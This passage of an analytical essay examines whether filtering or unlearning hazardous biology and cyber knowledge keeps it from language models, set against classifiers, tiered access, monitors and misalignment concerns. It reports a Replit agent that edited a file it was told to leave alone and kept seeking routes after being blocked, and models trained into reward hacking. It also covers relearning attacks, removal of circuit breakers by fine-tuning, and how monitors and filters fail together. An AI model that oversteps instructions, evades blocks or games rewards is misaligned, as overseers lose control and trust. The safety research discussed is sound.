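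Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, accepts that crude filtering will struggle to be precise, but he thinks researchers know too little about filtering to say how precise it could become. His team found that the loss of harmless knowledge depends heavily on what replaces the removed documents. When they replaced documents flagged as a biological risk with extra general biology, most of that loss disappeared. This makes sense if the filter was removing a lot of ordinary biology by mistake, since the replacements restore roughly the amount of biology the model would have read.

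The filtered models also did not score notably worse on the biology questions in MMLU. O'Brien concludes that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous abilities.

His result counters the claim that removing hazardous knowledge must also remove general biology. It is weaker evidence about recombination, because a model with only about 7 billion parameters is poor at combining what it knows into anything complicated, and Barez and colleagues are worried about models that are good at it. College-level questions are also some distance from hazardous virology, and a vaccine researcher's questions are much closer. In the Challenger experiment, the model kept its general knowledge but lost most of the facts closest to the target.

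O'Brien himself thinks multiple-choice tests have many limitations. He wants people who report that filtering damages a model to say how much neighbouring dual-use knowledge was lost with the dangerous knowledge, what they put in place of the removed documents, and whether they tested with textbook questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts. These questions are also worth asking about the positive results. Finer filters may help. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens instead of whole documents preserved more of the neighbouring biology.

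### One model for the public and one for registered scientists

O'Brien's other reply is that most people would never notice the loss. He suggests that specialist biology may benefit a fairly small number of scientists, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then serve the two groups separately:

1. The developer pretrains one model entirely on filtered data.
2. One copy goes straight to ordinary post-training and becomes the public model. O'Brien guesses that it would serve more than 99% of users and might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student.
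3. A second copy continues pretraining on the documents that the filter took out, along with any other sensitive material, and then has its own post-training. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, can use it.

The plan relies on the fact that a filtered model can still learn the missing subject if it is trained on enough data. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but the developer can also use it to make the second model. Judging by the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, the second model could cost little compared with the first, although the developer would still have to do post-training and safety testing twice. GRAM, which uses removable modules, aims for the same arrangement in one training run.

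A restriction without such an exception can hinder public health work. Digital Trends reported that Claude's restrictions hampered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak, presumably the one on the cruise ship MV Hondius. Hantaviruses usually reach people through rodent droppings, but the strain on the ship can also pass between people. PhillyVoice's *CDC boosts staff monitoring hantavirus but says public health risk remains low* (2026) reported at least 11 confirmed or suspected cases by mid-May, three of them fatal.

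Anthropic can relax Claude's safeguards for a particular customer, but that would not have helped if the knowledge had been removed from the model. Under O'Brien's plan, the CDC would have had the second model if registration had kept up with events. The agency's hantavirus team grew from three people to about 100 during the outbreak, so most of them would have needed access at short notice. Registering whole institutions would handle this better than registering individuals.

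Registration also has to keep out scientists who shouldn't have access. The people in Anthropic's five cases of suspicious biological research in September 2026 were researchers. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in every case the company suspected links to a government or military in a country it had banned, or found that the users had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. One group worked through another company's platform and wanted help with a grant application for research that would repeatedly mutate chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

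Anonymous users would have trouble registering, but a state laboratory with a respectable name and real publications might not, and its staff would find the second model more useful than anyone else would. O'Brien's plan therefore protects better against untrained members of the public than against government programmes. It also assumes that the company keeps the second model on its own servers. A developer who publishes weights could release only the general model, but anyone who downloaded it and had suitable data could carry out the third step themselves.

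### Why attack skills are harder to isolate

Most people who use AI for biology don't need advanced virology, but most people who use it for programming need it to program well, and an attacker's skills are hard to distinguish from ordinary programming skills.

To fix a flaw in a company's software, an engineer looks for places where unexpected input makes the program misbehave, constructs an input that triggers the fault to confirm it is real, and then corrects the code. An attacker also has to find and trigger the fault, but then builds on it to gain control of the system. Even this last step doesn't clearly separate the two jobs, because defenders often write working attacks to test their own systems.

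In biology, a filter can look for papers on particular viruses. A cybersecurity filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model would still learn how programs work and fail from code, manuals and reports of ordinary bugs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model recombining basic programming concepts to rebuild a security exploit. This is more convincing than their chemical example. A model can work out a new exploit from the code it is given and can often run the program to test the attack, whereas the properties of a new virus have to be found in a laboratory.

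Removal can also make a model worse at defence. Barez and colleagues point out that a model with no detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise or avoid them in new situations. Such a model, used as a programming assistant, could write insecure code for thousands of customers.

Scores on WMDP don't show this difficulty clearly. In the tests of CUT by Li and colleagues, cybersecurity even looked like the easier subject, since Zephyr's score fell all the way to chance. But Zephyr knew little about cybersecurity to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Xiao and colleagues used, started with a much higher score, and the relearning attack recovered more of it than it did in biology:

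| Treatment of Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| The same, then a relearning attack | 26.4% | 31.6% |

If we subtract 25 points for guessing, the share of Llama's original biology score that remained after relearning was:

$$\frac{26.4-25}{64.0-25}\approx 4\%$$

For cybersecurity it was:

$$\frac{31.6-25}{57.6-25}\approx 20\%$$

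Without MCU, the same calculation gives 12% for biology and 37% for cybersecurity, as we would expect if the model's remaining knowledge of computing helped it relearn the security material. This evidence is weak, though, because the attacker trained on different text for each subject, and knowing one answer may help with others more in one set of questions than in the other.

The larger problem is that WMDP tests cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions. A model could lose the names and details of many attacks and still be able to read a program and find that it mishandles its input. Li and colleagues also had trouble separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, because their method did most of its unintended damage in computer security, a subject that defenders study.

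Research on localisation has not settled the matter either. GRAM had a cybersecurity module, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the tests measured how well the model predicts the next token, not how well it performs real tasks. It also says that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The post does not name any, but finding flaws in software is an obvious candidate. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* similarly says that methods that edit selected parts of a trained model assume a developer can isolate the target knowledge, which is only approximately true at scale.

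### The same weights under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's main releases of 2026 used safeguards outside the model's weights to limit access to dangerous knowledge. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model, launched in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. The company said it had set the safeguards cautiously, they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

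This approach separates users, as O'Brien's does, but does not separate knowledge. It suits cybersecurity better than removing knowledge does, because defenders want the same ability that worries everyone else. Anthropic says earlier work with these partners had already helped them secure critically important software.

The company repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it calls "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Birchler, 2026, *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here*). Organisations get Mythos 5.1 through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*. The life sciences programme resembles the registration O'Brien proposed for biologists, except that the public model has the same weights as Mythos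 5.1.

Fable 5.1 also has a more exact rule about cybersecurity. The model can look for flaws in software, but when a user wants code that exploits one, the system switches to an Opus model, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5.1 e Mythos 5.1 sono più sicuri e rispettano l'AI Act*. The rule applies at the one point where an attacker's work differs from an engineer's. Safeguards that examine each request can try to enforce it, but enforcing it inside the weights would mean teaching a model to find and confirm a flaw without being able to exploit it.

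Screening each request also makes a model less useful, and comparing the two versions gives a rough measure of how much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests an AI on tasks it carries out by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Newsbricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Models*. Since the weights are identical, the safeguards must account for the difference, apart from chance variation between runs. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, as paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*.

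The public model therefore lost 5.1 points, or about 8% of its score, on ordinary computing work. That was after improvements that, by the company's count, had cut false alarms in cybersecurity by 60%. False alarms on harmless medical questions had fallen by 85%. The two kinds of request may have started with different false alarm rates, but the figures fit the idea that harmless medical questions are easier to tell from dangerous biology than harmless programming is from an attack.

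A developer can reduce this problem by improving the safeguards, without retraining the model, and can lift them for a customer who turns out to need more access. But the hazardous ability stays in every copy of the model, so anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1.

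## Knowledge the model gets from tools, documents and reasoning

Even if a developer solved every problem described so far and trained a model with no hazardous knowledge in its weights, a user could still paste a virology paper into the chat, let the model search the web, or ask it to work out the missing knowledge from the biology it does know. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and others, who call this problem "ununlearning". The objection doesn't depend on how easily an attacker can retrain a model.

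### A paper pasted into the chat

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether documents could supply the knowledge missing from the models they had trained without dual-use biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. Each model took the test twice, "closed-book" with only the question and "open-book" with the abstract in the prompt.

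On the new questions, the filtered model scored close to chance closed-book, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when it had a paragraph of text to read. O'Brien and colleagues say the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on both memory and the document. On the hard-to-guess WMDP questions, filtering had lowered the score from 43.0% to 34.0%, and from 36.3% to 26.8% when the model could not compare the options.

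The experiment shows that a filtered model can answer questions about a text it is given. This is unsurprising, because Claude wrote the questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract at hand. It would matter more if a filtered model could use several papers to make a plan or to explain why an experiment had failed. The test did not cover that, and such small models would probably have done badly at it. Much larger models are better at such work, so the experiment may understate the problem for them.

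A novice may also not know which papers to choose. The papers in the forget set average roughly 6,000 tokens each, so a million-token prompt would hold about 160 of them.

One safeguard, circuit breaking, did work against the abstracts. It scrambles a model's activations when the subject is hazardous, whether the text comes from memory or from the user. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to the filtered models, the models failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning easily removes circuit breaking, and no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking could help a company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, but it does much less for an open-weight release.

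A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers only for trusted users. This would be cheaper than the second model that Kyle O'Brien proposed for registered biologists, because it needs no extra training. But a model probably understands a subject less well when it has only just read the papers than when it was trained on them.

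### Agents that search the web

An agent is a model running inside a program that lets it take actions. In the simplest kind of search agent, the model writes a query, the program puts the resulting pages into the model's context (the text it can currently read), and the model decides what to look up next. The user no longer has to find the relevant papers or know that they exist.

Web search is a particular problem for data filtering because pretraining data comes largely from the public web. A page filtered out of the training data usually stays online, where an agent may find it. Filtering therefore offers the most protection when the material has since disappeared from the web, is behind a paywall or is hard to recognise as relevant.

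O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model is likely to add little uplift. This is convincing for single facts but less convincing for finding, comparing and explaining sources, which is much of what people use these models for. Some of the advantage that models gave novices in the study of computer-based biology tasks must have come from what the models already knew and some from their skill in handling information, but the researchers did not separate the two. A trial could do so by comparing novices who have only a search engine, novices with a filtered model that can search, and novices with an unfiltered model that can search.

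A filtered model may also search badly, because choosing search terms and noticing when a source is wrong both take some background in the subject. In the open-book test, every model received the right abstract, with nothing misleading or contradictory. Real search results are messier, so the test probably shows a filtered model at its best.

### Working the answer out

Reasoning is the hardest route to close, because the material it needs may be entirely harmless. Suppose two facts, A and B, together imply a third:

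$$A \land B \Rightarrow C$$

If a model can deduce fact C from facts A and B, deleting only C achieves little, because the model can deduce it again whenever someone asks.

Take the fact that Neil Armstrong was 38 when he walked on the Moon. A model that has lost this fact but knows that he was born in August 1930 and landed in July 1969 can do the subtraction. The developer then has three options:

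- Delete one of the two dates. The model then gets other questions about Armstrong or Apollo 11 wrong.
- Remove the ability to subtract, which would ruin the model for most purposes.
- Teach the model to subtract everywhere except here. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so an exception like this is likely to be either shallow, and easy for an attacker to undo, or so broad that it damages other arithmetic.

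Armstrong's exact heart rate at the moment of landing, which doctors on the ground were monitoring, is an example of a fact that a model can't recover by reasoning once a developer has deleted it. The model could guess that the rate was high, but it couldn't derive the exact figure from its other knowledge.

Hazardous biology includes some facts that come from experiments and others that a model can work out from general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues print sample questions from WMDP that show both. One asks which mutations kept appearing when researchers studied how a strain of bird flu spreads through the air between mammals, and the answer is an experimental observation. Another asks what attributes an agent needs to be effective in a terrorist attack, and a model with a general knowledge of disease could reason its way to much of the answer. Removing hazardous knowledge is therefore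 far better at keeping experimental results from a model than general principles.

Most interesting conclusions take more than one step, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *n* steps with probability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

A model that is right 90% of the time at each step completes a ten-step argument about 35% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time completes it about 90% of the time. Deleting a conclusion that takes ten steps to derive from ordinary knowledge would therefore hinder a weak reasoner considerably but a strong one hardly at all. This calculation is simplified, since real reasoners can recheck their work.

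Every dangerous technology was first worked out by people who didn't already have it, and some people use this to take the argument further. But those inventors had laboratories and spent years testing ideas that failed. A model without a laboratory can copy their reasoning, but it needs a user to run the experiments, and a user who can do that is no longer a novice.

So far, filtering has worked better as models grow, the opposite of what we would expect if capable models filled in the missing knowledge. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in experiments by Rathi and Radford and in tests of GRAM, the method with removable modules. These results are weak evidence about reasoning, though, because the researchers mostly measured how well models predict text, and none of the models could reason at length as current leading systems do. A model that can't predict the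 next word of a medical paper may still be able to work out one of its conclusions if given an hour.

### Why Anthropic decided against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons but decided it wasn't the right fit. He shares the aims of the researchers who favour removal. The main attraction of removal, he said, is that Anthropic would not have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model knew little about a dangerous topic, a benefit that other safety approaches rarely offer.

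He then gave his reasons against it:

1. Filtering out only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had a relatively small effect on what the models could do in those fields.
2. He expected the problem to grow as AIs use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried to filter the material that reaches a model this way too, but this did not give enough assurance against misuse.
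3. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but it would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry.
4. A model without that knowledge would be much less useful for science, and Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss.

Anthropic relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Wei said they give a high level of defence, adapt to different threats and are easy to update when attackers find new jailbreaks. Changing a pretraining filter, by contrast, means training the model again.

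Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He said the balance could look quite different for other kinds of misuse and for misalignment, and he wouldn't rule out filtering subjects with little dual-use content.

Anthropic also remains interested in controlling what a model knows, which it describes in its post on GRAM as a more robust protection against misuse than refusals and classifiers. But it says it is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

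### How good is the evidence behind the decision?

Wei gave no numbers, and several researchers found his account not detailed enough to settle the matter. Kyle O'Brien welcomed it but asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages, and whether it had tried to restore any lost biology knowledge by further training on safe text. He also asked whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

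Other readers noted that some of Wei's main points are predictions, such as what would happen as models use more tools and what better filtering would probably require. They also asked what had changed since August 2025, when Anthropic's report on filtering sounded optimistic. One suspected that the company had simply moved to cheaper methods. Another objected that a good argument counts as evidence even without an experiment.

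The 2025 report and Wei's account may not conflict. The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported was a fall of about three points on the test, which a company could also call a relatively small effect. This is only a possible explanation, because Wei did not say which experiments he had in mind.

A participant in one discussion of his post offered another account, in which Anthropic filtered some weapons-related text from the training data of Claude Opus 4 to keep the model below the level of ability at which its safety policy requires stricter protections, but could not be confident that this had worked. The claim is unconfirmed, but it fits what Anthropic published at the time. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company as saying that it "could not rule out" that Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to make such weapons. They also list the model's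 system card, its published safety report, among documents that mention filtering. If the account is right, Anthropic was testing whether a filtered model is safe enough even with search tools, and a filter could fail that test and still make many attacks harder.

A thorough experiment would have been affordable, at least on small models. O'Brien and colleagues put one of their training runs at about 3.14 × 10²² operations, which would cost roughly $100,000 at the chip speed and $4 hourly price used above for the protein models. The same comparison on a leading model would cost far more, so Wei's caution is easier to understand at that scale.

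His argument about tools has the best public support of his reasons, because the open-book experiment found the same weakness in independently trained models. His claim that narrow filters do little fits the results from OpenAI's gpt-oss but not those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter was broader than he seems to have had in mind. His argument about the cost to science is the least certain. Small models kept their college-level biology after filtering, but models that small would not help much with research anyway.

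### What rediscovery costs the attacker

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, answer the objection that a model can regain removed knowledge from documents and reasoning. They consider a user who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology so that it can derive dangerous instructions. If the model is closed, the developer can inspect everything that enters the context and step in before the instructions come out. Even if the developer doesn't notice, the user has to supply millions of tokens of virology and someone has to pay for the model to read them, whereas a user of an unfiltered model would only have to ask the question.

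They conclude that keeping the model from learning virology is at least as good as letting it learn. This is true for security, since removal never makes an attacker's job easier, but the conclusion leaves out the loss to legitimate users that troubled Wei.

The extra work that removal creates for an attacker depends on the information they need. A search agent can find one result from one paper in minutes. Months of advice on failed experiments would require the model to consult a large literature repeatedly, because the documents aren't retained after a conversation ends unless the program stores notes. Fine-tuning avoids this repetition by putting the knowledge into the weights, but it requires assembling a dataset. Removal is therefore likely to hinder attackers most in the long projects that most worry misuse researchers, although nobody has measured this.

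### If monitoring works, is filtering unnecessary?

Wei's point about tools leads to a dilemma for developers who filter training data. A model with search tools can find what the filter removed, so the developer needs some way to stop it from using the hazardous material it finds, such as monitoring conversations or training the model not to help. If that safeguard works, it will also stop the model from using hazardous knowledge in its weights, and filtering is unnecessary. If it fails, filtering won't prevent misuse, because the model can look up what it lacks.

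The dilemma assumes that each safeguard either works or doesn't. Real safeguards fail some of the time, and the question is whether they fail on the same attempts. For an attack to succeed, it has to get past the monitor, and the filter has to make no difference:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{monitor fails})\times P(\text{filter fails}\mid\text{monitor fails})$$

Suppose the monitor misses 10 attempts in every 100, and the filter stops half of all attempts. If the two fail independently, 5 of those 10 succeed. If the filter fails every time the monitor does, all 10 succeed, the same number as with the monitor alone.

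Whether the filter and the monitor fail together depends on the attack. A user who disguises a dangerous question may get it past the monitor, but the model still lacks the virology knowledge that the filter kept out of its weights. The filter can't stop a user from supplying that knowledge by pasting in papers, but it still helps by forcing the attacker to include hazardous text, which is easier for the monitor to recognise. An attacker could disguise the papers as well, though hiding a hundred papers is harder than hiding one question.

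Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data and monitoring conversations are both likely to fail when a model can reason its way to that knowledge from harmless facts. Developers deliberately keep ordinary biology in the training data, and a monitor that judges each message separately won't flag ordinary biology questions. A monitor that follows a whole conversation, or all of a user's questions over several weeks, has a better chance of detecting where the questions lead.

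A pretraining filter and a monitor could also fail together, because both need a classifier that recognises hazardous text. If a company trains the two classifiers on the same examples, documents in an unfamiliar language or style may get past both. Training them on separately collected examples would make this less likely.

The dilemma's logic is therefore wrong, but Wei's decision doesn't depend on it. A filter prevents fewer attacks as the monitor improves. In the example, the filter stops 5 attacks in 100 when the monitor misses 10 in 100, but only 1 in 200 when the monitor misses 1 in 100. It hinders biologists just as much in both cases. A company with a very good monitor could reasonably decide that the filter isn't worth it. It is less clear that any company has one, given how quickly Cisco's testers got past the safeguards of the leading chatbots.

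Once the weights leave the company's servers, the company can't monitor how people use the model, so filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data no longer duplicates another safeguard. Filtering then protects against misuse of knowledge that the person holding the weights can't find online or can't understand, and can't get the model to work out.

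## Why misalignment researchers say knowledge is not the problem

Most of the critics so far would like to keep hazardous knowledge from attackers and doubt that removal does it. Researchers who worry chiefly about misalignment have an objection that would stand even if removal worked perfectly. It has four premises:

1. The gravest risk from AI is a system with aims its makers did not want.
2. Removing facts from a model leaves its aims as they were.
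3. A system capable enough to be dangerous can regain the facts.
4. Effort is therefore better spent elsewhere, for example on giving models the right aims.

### Where unwanted aims would come from

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, describes how a model might come to have such aims. The group thinks pretraining has only a minor influence on what a model wants and that two kinds of post-training matter more. In one, researchers reward answers that fit chosen values, such as honesty. In the other, the model works through large numbers of coding and mathematics problems, and training reinforces whatever strategies solve them. The group expects companies to rely more on problem-solving as they run out of internet text, and it expects this training to produce a drive to succeed and to gain power,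 since both help with almost any problem.

Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a critical file, the easiest solution to its problem, even though its instructions told it to leave the file alone. After the company blocked its access, the agent kept looking for other ways to make the change. In the group's scenario, a much more capable AI treats everything except success at its tasks as an annoying constraint, like a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must.

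This account doesn't involve hazardous knowledge, so people who accept it see little point in removing virology knowledge from models. But one disobedient coding agent is a long way from an AI that threatens humanity, so the first premise rests on a forecast about later systems. Misuse researchers can answer that people who want to kill large numbers of others already exist, while an AI with comparable aims is a prediction. A company can ban a malicious user, though, whereas every copy of a misaligned model it runs would have the same aims. Nobody has measured either risk well enough to settle which is larger.

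### Two imagined models

Suppose two models have equal general ability. One wants power at people's expense, but its developer has removed everything it knew about pathogens. The other wants what its developer wants and knows as much virology as a specialist.

The hostile model can't tell anyone how to make a virus more dangerous, but it can still deceive its developer, sabotage the research it helps with or break into computers, because none of these requires knowledge of virology. Removing that knowledge didn't change what the model would try to do, which is consistent with the second premise.

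The well-meaning model would never start an attack, but it could still contribute to one. It might help, in good faith, a user who claims to be working on a vaccine. Anyone who holds its weights could also fine-tune it to give it different aims, since good aims are stored in the same weights as refusals and may be no harder to change. The well-meaning model's developer has dealt with misalignment but left much of the misuse problem in place, while the hostile model's developer has done the reverse.

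Aims and knowledge can also be separated in real models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models to assign trading ships in an invented world, where a dispatcher could follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

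Then they repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet it knew the charter's rules about as well as the other version did, and in conversation it was about as likely to claim that it preferred rules to profit.

This shows that a model's motives can change while its knowledge stays the same. The second premise requires the reverse, that knowledge can change while motives stay the same, and the closest evidence for that is indirect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares several fine-tuned models whose results worsened by similar amounts on a group of safety tests that included WMDP. The models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents, so the change in WMDP scores did not track the misbehaviour.

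### Roger's reply

Fabien Roger, who devised the retraining test with Aghyad Deeb, accepts that removing information does not change a model's aims. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, he argues that it is still worth doing, because a misaligned AI needs knowledge to cause serious harm, just as a human attacker does. He thinks the useful comparison is between a hostile model without the knowledge and the same model with it restored.

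He proposes removing much more than virology:

| Knowledge to remove | What a misaligned AI would lose | Could it work this out again? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, especially virology | The ability to threaten people with a biological weapon | Very hard from scratch |
| Facts about its situation, such as who runs the company that built it | Much of what it would need for planning | Very hard from scratch |
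| Accounts of how a misaligned AI might gain power | Ready-made plans | Probably, given enough time to think |
| Known software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and persuasion strategies | Ready-made means of attack | Probably, given enough time to think |

Roger thinks removing the first two kinds would probably reduce the danger even from an AI that is very good at reasoning in ways people can't follow. He expects removing the last two to help if developers also do at least basic monitoring.

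Some AIs would have to keep the material. One that defends software needs to know about vulnerabilities, and one that researches misalignment needs to know what misalignment is. Roger therefore imagines a developer making several variants of a model, perhaps by pretraining a minimal one and then adding knowledge of particular fields. Kyle O'Brien suggested something similar for biologists, and GRAM's removable modules take a similar approach. But the variants that keep dangerous knowledge could also be misaligned.

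Roger thinks one way to remove information is to bury it among false facts. If 90% of the software vulnerabilities an AI remembered were invented and it couldn't tell which, an attempt to use one would probably fail and expose the AI. But the simplest version of this idea failed when Deeb and Roger tried it, and false biology did not help O'Brien and colleagues either. Roger also sees ethical problems. Users might receive the false facts, and a company that had lied to its models could find it harder to get them to believe its promises.

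Roger also argues that developers can check whether removal has worked. A misaligned model might deliberately do badly on an exam about viruses, so a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The retraining test should avoid this problem, because fine-tuning the model on some of the facts pushes it to answer as well as it can on the others. Roger considers removal easier to evaluate than other ways of limiting what knowledge an AI can use.

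Results from the test have mostly been discouraging so far, and Roger describes the methods he and Deeb examined as much closer to refusal training than to removal. He is arguing for a technology that he hopes will exist. He lists data filtering as one candidate, but warns that a large model might guess the missing facts and that developers would have to succeed on the first try, because experiments on small models don't reveal everything about a large one.

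How much removal would help also depends on what the developer leaves in. Suppose a misaligned AI has several ways to cause a catastrophe, with chances of success *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and chooses the most promising:

$$P(\text{success})=\max(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

If a misaligned AI's cyberattack would succeed 10% of the time and its biological threat 8% of the time (invented figures), removing all its virology knowledge changes nothing, because it would have chosen the cyberattack anyway. With the figures reversed, removal lowers its chance of success from 10% to 8%. Filters aimed only at biology, which most of the experiments have tested, are therefore a weak defence against misalignment even if they are a good one against misuse. A developer would have to make every kind of attack harder, and cyberattacks are the most difficult case because the skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

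Facts about the AI's situation are a partial exception. Almost any plan depends on them, so removing them might make all plans less likely to succeed. Barez and colleagues suggested removing situational awareness for a similar reason. But an AI that works inside a company will learn a good deal about the company from its daily work, even if its pretraining data contained little about it.

### Systems that can regain the facts

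Roger names two things that removal can't prevent. A model can use permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. If developers want an AI to help students with hacking exercises, removing information won't stop it from helping criminals with the same techniques. A model can also rediscover the removed knowledge or read it in a document. Jerry Wei of Anthropic feared that models with search tools would do this.

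The third premise is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. A novice who wants a weapon may not know which papers to paste into the chat, and may give up after a few failures. A misaligned AI that wanted the same knowledge would search for it itself and could try for much longer. It would still need a laboratory or human help to get experimental results that it couldn't look up.

Roger agrees that AIs will rediscover removed knowledge more easily as they improve. He expects removal to help during the critical period when AIs first become both very dangerous and very useful, especially if they reach that point without a radical change in how companies build them. He says removal "won't reduce the risk of takeover from radically superintelligent AIs".

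Much of the disagreement is about how long AIs will be dangerous without being far beyond human ability. If that period lasts only months, a safeguard that works only during it is worth little, and researchers might as well work on AIs' aims from the start. If it lasts for years, and people can use the AIs of that time for alignment work, such a safeguard could matter a lot. Someone who worries only about superintelligence can accept everything Roger says and still not want to work on unlearning.

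### Filtering stories about bad AIs

The second premise is about facts such as how a virus spreads, but some researchers think that what people have written about AI does affect a model's aims. The alignment researcher Alex Turner described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. The internet is full of fiction and technical discussion in which AIs deceive or attack people. A model trained on this text and then used as an AI assistant may behave the way AIs do in those texts. If so, a developer could improve a model's aims by filtering such text out of its training data. One objection in the discussion of the post was that an AI that helps to align other AIs has to know how they can go wrong.

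AI Futures Project is sceptical because it thinks a model's aims come from post-training. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, although most internet writers care less about the subject. The group also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents. Some of these described Claude as a habitual reward hacker, meaning a model that gets high scores through tricks instead of doing the task. Claude then did more reward hacking, but most of the increase disappeared after any post-training that dealt with its behaviour.

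Tice, Radmard and colleagues, including Kyle O'Brien, ran the first controlled test in pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared a filtered model with the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*. Their blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with negative mentions of other intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that passed the filter, so both models trained on the same amount of text.

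Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed AIs behaving well. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can pass on either its developers' goals or its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not the ones from textbooks. The table shows how often each model, before post-training, chose the misaligned action:

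| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did change how the model behaved, so the second premise is not true of every kind of text. It also had little effect on general ability, with the average over seven tests going from 0.49 to 0.48 after post-training. But a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect the lack of a settled tendency more than bad behavior learned from science fiction.

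Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the added documents often show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, while the filtered model has hardly encountered such choices. They still think filtering is useful for some technical material, such as detailed discussion of how developers supervise models.

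The advantage lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. The models were too small to be tested on long tasks.

### Do the effects last in larger models?

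OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. Between pretraining and post-training, a stage known as midtraining, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about misbehaving AIs. The third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training but not safety training, because safety training could have hidden the documents' effect.

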